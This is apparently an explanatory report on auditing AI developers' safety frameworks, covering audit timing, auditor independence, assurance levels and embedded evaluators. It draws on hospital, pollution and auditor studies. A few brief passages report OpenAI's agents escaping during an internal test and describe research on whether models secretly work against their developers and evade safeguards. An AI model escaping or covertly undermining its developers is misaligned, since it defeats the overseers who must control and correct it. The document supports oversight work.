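The dates followed a fixed cycle unrelated to the weather, so the gap is hard to explain except as a response to the schedule. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, though it stressed that its results didn't show malicious behavior at any particular site. It advised the EPA to restrict access to the schedule and regularly compare the monitors' readings with other measurements, and the EPA agreed.

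The Inspector General also found about 4 percent more fine-particle pollution when daily monitors were offline. Local agencies could be switching monitors off when they expect bad air, though smoke or heat might also disable them. When an AI developer is monitored continuously, missing data should therefore trigger an alert, just as a bad reading does.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared about 245,000 admissions during inspection weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks before and after. The patients were on Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, and were admitted to 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

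Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.22). At major teaching hospitals the rate fell from 6.41 to 5.93 percent, or by 0.38 points after adjustment. The researchers also shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5 percent of the drops found with the shuffled dates.

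Patients couldn't have chosen to come during an unannounced inspection, and the two groups were similar in health and number, so the comparison is fair. If the inspections caused the difference, they prevented about 290 deaths among patients admitted in inspection weeks. But the confidence interval nearly reaches zero, so the true effect could be tiny.

The researchers suspect that staff were more vigilant because inspectors were watching. *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article by Miller, reports that the effect faded soon after the inspectors left. Most of the things inspectors check didn't explain the effect either. Infections, for example, were no less common, so an inspector's checklist would not have shown the improvement. Fox News quoted Barnett as saying that more than 98 percent of facilities passed, so nearly all of these hospitals also counted as passing in ordinary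 weeks, when slightly more patients died.

This suggests that staff could do somewhat better than they usually did, and that a visit every two or three years didn't get them to keep it up. Healthcare Dive reported that year-round vigilance at large teaching hospitals could mean 3,600 fewer deaths. That estimate assumes people can stay as alert all year as they are for one week, which the hand-washing study gives some reason to doubt.

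A surprise audit keeps people from preparing, but it doesn't stop them from behaving differently once the inspectors are in the building. It also may not always reveal more than an announced one. *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomized trial at 23 Danish hospitals. All of them expected a visit on a known date, but inspectors came to 12 of them about three months early. Across 113 indicators and some 16,000 measurements, inspectors found only 0.6 percentage points more noncompliance on the surprise visits, a difference that chance could easily explain.

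The trial is weaker evidence against surprise visits than it looks. The results stayed private and couldn't affect a hospital's accreditation, so hospitals had little reason to prepare for the announced visits. The data are also compatible with surprise visits finding up to 2.5 percentage points more noncompliance, a large increase on a base of about 4 percent. Surprise should matter most when a bad result has serious consequences, as it would for a developer whose release depends on the audit.

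An auditor can run a surprise check on a frontier developer without visiting, by pulling the live access list on a day of their choosing or sending test requests from an ordinary account. The backup program at Larkfield could read the weights without approval for 63 days. Four checks on random days of the year would have had a 53 percent chance of catching a lapse of that length while it was happening. Four evenly spaced checks would have had a 69 percent chance, because random dates can bunch together, but anyone who wanted to hide a lapse could work around evenly spaced dates. Checking on one random day in each quarter gives a chance of 57 to 69 percent, depending on when the lapse falls, and nobody can predict the day.

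### Matching the interval to the measure

The interval model also works in reverse. If a control should operate 95 percent of the time, the longest acceptable interval is about 0.1/r. These rates are invented too:

| Measure | Lapse rate per month | Longest interval for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight of safety decisions | 1% | 10 months |
| Quarterly review of access rights | 5% | 2 months |
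| Cap on outgoing data that many engineers can change | 50% | 6 days |

The results roughly agree with the timing that Brundage and colleagues propose. A yearly audit is about right for the board, and a script can check the cap every six days, so people don't need to. The right interval depends on the possible harm as well as the speed of change. If a lapse in access reviews could be catastrophic and the target were 99 percent, the interval would shrink from two months to 12 days. The company would then do better to automate part of the review or add a second safeguard.

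Frequent audits are expensive. Homewood and colleagues list reviewers' fees, managers' and employees' time, and lawyers to oversee what reviewers can access. Some of these costs are the same even for a small review, which burdens small companies most. Fixed costs also mean that twice as many checks needn't cost twice as much. In Zou's data, a pollution monitor cost about $21,000 a year when it ran every sixth day and $41,000 when it ran daily, so six times as many readings cost about twice as much. An auditor who keeps secure access between visits and already knows the systems could probably make similar savings. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to coordinate with the reviewers and involving lawyers early.

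Testing can also cause faults, such as when someone reconnects a component incorrectly afterwards, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Tables from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, therefore give optimum test intervals for components with different failure rates. Testing more often than that makes the components available less of the time. Some electricity companies took staff off maintenance to prepare for audits, and a frontier developer could likewise take people off reviewing alerts.

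A rough calculation can balance the costs. If an audit costs C and each month without the control causes expected harm L, the total cost per month is about

C/T + LrT/2

which is lowest when

T = √(2C / (rL))

If an audit costs $100,000, expected harm (L) is $1 million a month and r is 5 percent, the best interval between audits is two months. Nobody knows L for a safeguard against severe AI risks, but the interval depends on the square root of L, so an estimate four times too high or too low changes the interval only by a factor of two.

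A developer shouldn't choose the audit interval on its own, because it pays for the whole audit while much of the harm from a missing safeguard would fall on other people. Under the formula, a developer that counted only a quarter of the harm would audit every four months instead of every two.

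## Who audits, who pays and how much assurance results

A developer that picks and pays its own auditor can influence the findings without asking for a favor, because the auditor knows it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Homewood and colleagues point out that small auditors may feel this pressure most, since one large client can supply much of their income. But a reputation for honesty is also worth money to an auditor, which gives it a reason to report accurately. It is hard to tell which incentive is stronger because outsiders rarely know what an honest report would have contained, but researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat found a way to measure this.

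### An experiment with environmental auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution three times a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for false reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

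The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them had to use a new system with four parts:

- *Random assignment.* The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant couldn't choose another.
- *Central payment.* Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
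- *Repeat checks.* Engineers from independent colleges measured the same pollutants again for a random 20 percent of readings, without warning and typically within about ten days.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

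d = (a − b) / s

where a is the auditor's reading, b is the repeat reading and s is the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how much they vary. They averaged these scores for water and for air, then took the mean of the two. A score of zero means that the auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average, and a negative score means that they were too low. The researchers also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors, so that they could compare the two systems.

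Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less attention from the regulator. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Auditors under the old system underreported pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average, and the new system closed 50 to 70 percent of that gap. The improvement held within audit firms that worked under both systems at once, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and didn't depend on hiring more honest ones.

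About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so an accurate report put these plants at risk of the heaviest punishment.

The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if there were no repeat checks, and an auditor could still profit from a reputation for leniency if assignment weren't random. They also found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

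### Applying the Gujarat reforms to AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they offered to do more audits than the researchers needed. AI has far fewer qualified people. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation at specialized nonprofits and government institutes. A random draw from such a small group could assign a biosecurity specialist to check access logs, or send an auditor to a company in which they own shares. It would be better for an independent body to vet auditors in advance and draw only from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest. The developer could object to the choice but would have to give the body a reason.

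Repeat checks also deter less when there are fewer audits. In Gujarat, if the checks were independent, there was an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that they would cover at least one of an auditor's ten falsified readings. If an AI auditor falsified all three of its audits in a year and somebody repeated 20 percent of audits, the chance would be only 49 percent. An oversight body should therefore repeat part of every audit. A second team could easily rerun a sample of filter tests or recheck an access list against its approvals.

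No instrument can measure whether a safety framework is adequate. If auditors earned more for reaching the same judgment as a second team, they might try to guess what the second team would say. Pay for accuracy should cover only findings that somebody can measure again.

Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant, while most voluntary AI safeguards aren't backed by comparable authority, so better audit reports may change developers' behavior less than they changed the plants'. Another difference is that Gujarat's auditors handled nothing as valuable to a thief as model weights.

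Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the developer pay auditors directly, including a pool run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and payments from insurers or large customers. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well each works. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate estimates of risk, but mainly of the losses they would have to cover. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion gains little from learning that an accident could cost $100 billion. A levy looks more suitable for safeguards against the worst risks, provided the companies paying it don't control which auditors are hired.

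Other fields also limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, often to 10 or 15 percent. Under a 10 percent limit, an auditor that only audited AI developers' safety measures would need at least ten clients, and only about 12 companies have published frontier safety frameworks. A higher limit may be unavoidable at first, but the auditor should then publish the actual share. Lead auditors should also own no shares in the company, sell it no consulting and wait for a set period before moving between the audit firm and the company.

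Even an unpaid auditor isn't fully independent if it needs the developer's permission to test the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their findings to preserve access. A contract that guarantees access for several years, whatever the auditor finds, would reduce this risk. Auditors may also need legal protection, since a developer whose share price fell after an honest report could sue an auditor that has far less money.

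### Choosing among the candidates

Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of reviewer, including the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte). The table gives their ratings for four of the six kinds and the main threat to each one's independence, which they didn't rate.

| Candidate | AI expertise | Compliance review experience | Handling of sensitive information | Main threat to independence |
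|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | Selling consulting to the same client |
| AI evaluators, such as METR | High | Low | Medium | Needing access to future models |
| Security audit firms | Low | Medium | High | Ownership by a developer, as with Google's Mandiant |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Serving the client's legal interests |

These judgments date from 2025, and the evaluators have gained relevant experience since. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports and helped investigate OpenAI's July 2026 incident. The other two candidates were consulting firms, which know little about frontier AI but handle secrets well, and specialized AI audit firms, which know more about AI but have weaker security.

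Law firms are good at interviewing staff and gathering evidence. Their communications with a client may be legally privileged, which Homewood and colleagues consider an advantage. Privilege could make staff more candid, but it could also help a company keep bad findings secret, so a law firm is a poor choice to lead an audit meant for the public.

No single candidate covers everything, so a mixed team is best for most audits. At Larkfield, the fictional developer, accountants could check the approvals and access reviews, a security firm could search for unlisted copies of the weights, and an AI evaluator could try to get past the filter. But if the company hired them separately, each might assume another was checking the backup store. One lead auditor should therefore hire the others as subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole report. The lead auditor could also more easily use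 recent employees of AI companies, who could do a narrow technical task without leading the audit.

### AI Assurance Levels

An audit can be based on three weeks of testing or several years of unrestricted access, and readers need to know which. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe the difference. They call access *black-box* when the auditor sends requests to a model and reads its responses, *gray-box* when the auditor also sees some of the model's internal workings, and *white-box* when the auditor can examine the model fully.

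| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor may conclude | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access for weeks to a few months, with a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | "We found no sign of this danger in three weeks of testing" | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access for months, with internal records, sample logs and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | "We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules" | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
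| AAL-3, high | White-box access for years, with authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | "The company has done no large training run that it didn't disclose" | Possibly early 2027, but uncertain |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware, records and sites by several independent teams | Very little, apart from well-studied cryptography and the absence of unknown ways to cheat | "The company kept the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Possibly late 2027, but uncertain |

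An assurance level describes how confident readers can be in an audit's findings, whether those findings are good or bad. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's security is terrible.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. For voluntary measures, AAL-1 seems too low. They acknowledge that an AAL-1 auditor can't detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice, and many lapses are gaps of this kind. An AAL-1 audit would have missed Larkfield's unapproved backup account. At AAL-2, auditors can find careless work, selective reporting of test results and basic security failures, although they may still miss problems outside their samples.

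By the paper's rough estimates, an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million. The shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle for such a company than the price.

AAL-3 requires someone other than the developer to pay for the audit. A company that opened all its systems to an auditor would still not reach AAL-3 if it paid for the audit itself. AAL-4 is mainly for cases where nobody can rely on good faith, such as checking an agreement between the US and China. It would include surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and tests that destroy sample chips to look for tampering.

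### What developers' frameworks promise

Few frameworks commit developers to an audit of the whole framework, let alone one at a stated level of assurance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' promises of external audits and ranked G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, first.

| Company | Score | What its framework promised in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Yearly external audits of compliance with the framework |
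| Anthropic | 75% | Roughly yearly outside reviews of whether it followed its procedures |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside checks of security controls and safeguards, but no audit of the framework as a whole |
| Cohere | 25% | Outside penetration tests and red-teaming |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI | 10% each | Outside expertise in some form, but no firm commitment to an audit |

Anthropic's clause excluded "substantive outcomes" from review, so a reviewer could have confirmed that the company completed a risk assessment without judging its quality. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and publish them without interference, and all scored zero on that criterion.

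At least two of the texts have since changed. Anthropic's policy now provides for outside reviews of its risk reports. This is an improvement because the reports contain the company's reasoning about danger, which a purely procedural review would not cover. xAI issued a new framework in June 2026, so its low score applies only to the older text.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that evaluators who see only the finished model, shortly before release, can't examine how the company used earlier versions internally or whether its monitoring covered them. Apollo argues that such testing couldn't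 have caught the July attack on Hugging Face. This is convincing because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. However, Apollo had an interest in the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

The companies were slower to agree on what evaluators could publish. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated news report, both had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more flexible as the talks went on. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results.

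NDTV describes three tiers of access for evaluators at Anthropic. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The third tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has first-tier access and is checking the part of the August risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons. Readers of a favorable report need to know the evaluator's tier, because Anthropic can block publication of first-tier reports.

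OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Under its agreement, Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
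|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems, plus researchers who can explain them |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | What the particular assessment needs |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them | Apollo publishes two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations |
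| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrow ones, which METR can challenge publicly | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's program but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, because evaluators get access only to what each task needs, while an employee can look around more freely. He appears to be right on the published terms, since an evaluator who can open only the relevant files depends on someone at OpenAI to identify them. OpenAI presented the program as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which may well be true, because the accord asks for less than the pledge.

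OpenAI also set a more worrying condition, that Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn what the information was. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over faults that left no record, which evaluators often learn about only from employees.

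Both programs are small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is right that six people can't audit the whole company, but a small team can still answer a few well-chosen questions, as three outside reviewers did in six days after the July incident.

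The evaluators would also struggle to send many more people. Brundage and colleagues put METR's staff at about 21 to 50 in January 2026 and Apollo's at 15 to 20. If those figures still held, six people would be 12 to 29 percent of METR's staff and 30 to 40 percent of Apollo's. METR now works with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect its findings on both. Both developers still choose their evaluators, unlike the plants in the Gujarat experiment.

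METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2. METR's access goes well beyond AAL-1, but an AAL-3 auditor would have authority to examine everything, including the model architecture. As of late November 2026, both programs were only weeks old. Their first full reports will be a better test of the publication terms than the announcements.

### What the report should disclose

A useful audit report states what the auditor examined, what it left out and why, and whether the company refused access to anything. Brundage and colleagues also want the report to give the assurance level, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommended fixes. If a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is hiding. The report should also disclose who chose and paid the auditor, and how much of the auditor's income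 came from the company.

A public summary for Larkfield could be quite short:

> We examined access to Larkfield's model weights in 2025 at moderate assurance (AAL-2). Larkfield did not meet its objective. A backup program could read the weights without approval for 63 days. We found no evidence of theft. We did not assess whether two approvals are enough protection. Larkfield chose us and paid our fee, which was 18 percent of our income.

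The company's board and senior executives should receive the full report, and in some cases regulators should too. Other employees could get a lightly redacted version, which would let them notice if the auditor had misunderstood something. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company write a summary for the public, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Homewood and colleagues mention that the reviewer could write the summary instead. That seems safer, because a company can make a bad result hard to find without writing anything false.

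One argument for more secrecy is that people may speak more openly when they don't expect to read about it in the news. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, for example, keeps the results of its reviews confidential. A private review can help a company improve, but it gives outsiders almost no assurance. The details of an unrepaired weakness should stay private until the company has fixed it, and the public can learn about the failure afterwards.

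The company needs a chance to correct factual errors in the draft, and the final report should include its response where appropriate. But it shouldn't be able to remove a finding by fixing the problem quickly. If Larkfield removed the backup program's access a week before publication, the report should still describe the 63 days, because they show how well the control worked that year. If the two sides can't agree on a redaction, an independent arbitrator could decide.

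### What should follow a bad finding

Homewood and colleagues describe three possible responses when a reviewer finds that a company has broken its framework. The company can carry on as planned, delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, or delay them until it complies everywhere. These actions could include training a model, using it internally or releasing it.

If a company can carry on with releases before it has fixed the problems an audit finds, it has little reason to fix them. Making it wait for full compliance gives it the strongest reason, but would recreate the zero-deficiency problem from the electricity sector. Larkfield shouldn't have to delay a release because staff completed an access review five days late in July. An account that can read the weights without approval is a better reason to delay adding new weights to the same system.

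The middle option therefore seems best, but before the review begins, the company has to name the key areas and the actions it would delay. Homewood and colleagues would let the company ignore findings it disagrees with, which is a serious weakness because a developer with a release planned for next week has a strong reason to disagree. An independent person or body should settle such disputes. The auditor should also test the repair before the delay ends, since a company in a hurry may fix only the example in the report.

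Bad auditors should face consequences too. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body, modeled on the PCAOB, that could repeat selected audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Without a body like this, an auditor who approves everything may never face any penalty.

### Three packages for a first review

Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages. The last row of the table adds what each would leave unchecked.

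| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluator | A Big Four firm with experts in several fields |
| Information | Organization charts, board minutes and other high-level documents | Also process records and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Test a limited set of controls | Test a detailed set of controls |
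| Disclosure | Announce that the review took place | Publish the overall result and give key outsiders a summary | Publish a summary and give key outsiders detailed results |
| Response to a bad finding | No delays | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until a broader set of key areas complies |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |
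| Left unchecked | Whether staff do what the documents describe | Whether logs and live systems match the records | Whether the framework is good enough, and lapses between reviews |

The minimalist package is cheap and exposes few secrets, but it wouldn't reach even AAL-1, because the reviewer never tests a model. The review could reveal that nobody is responsible for a promised safeguard, but not that the person responsible has stopped doing the work. Since the company only has to announce that a review took place, the public might not learn the result.

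With the more ambitious package, a reviewer at Larkfield would find the late access review and could find the grant that had only one approval. The reviewer would probably miss the backup program, which appeared only in the live access list. The comprehensive package should catch it. But all three packages are compliance reviews, so a company with an easy framework could pass even the most thorough one.

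Companies can mix the packages as long as the parts fit together. For example, paying an AI evaluator to read organization charts would waste its expertise, and a reviewer can't test detailed controls using board minutes. Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two packages in their first review. The more ambitious of the two is the better starting point, because a light set of controls can grow into a detailed one.

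A developer could strengthen that package without paying for the comprehensive version. It could let the reviewer pull live access lists on random days, ask for a separate opinion on whether the most important safeguards are adequate, and have the reviewer write the public summary. It could also let an outside body choose the reviewer, which would cost little and remove one of the conflicts of interest that the Gujarat experiment was designed to fix.
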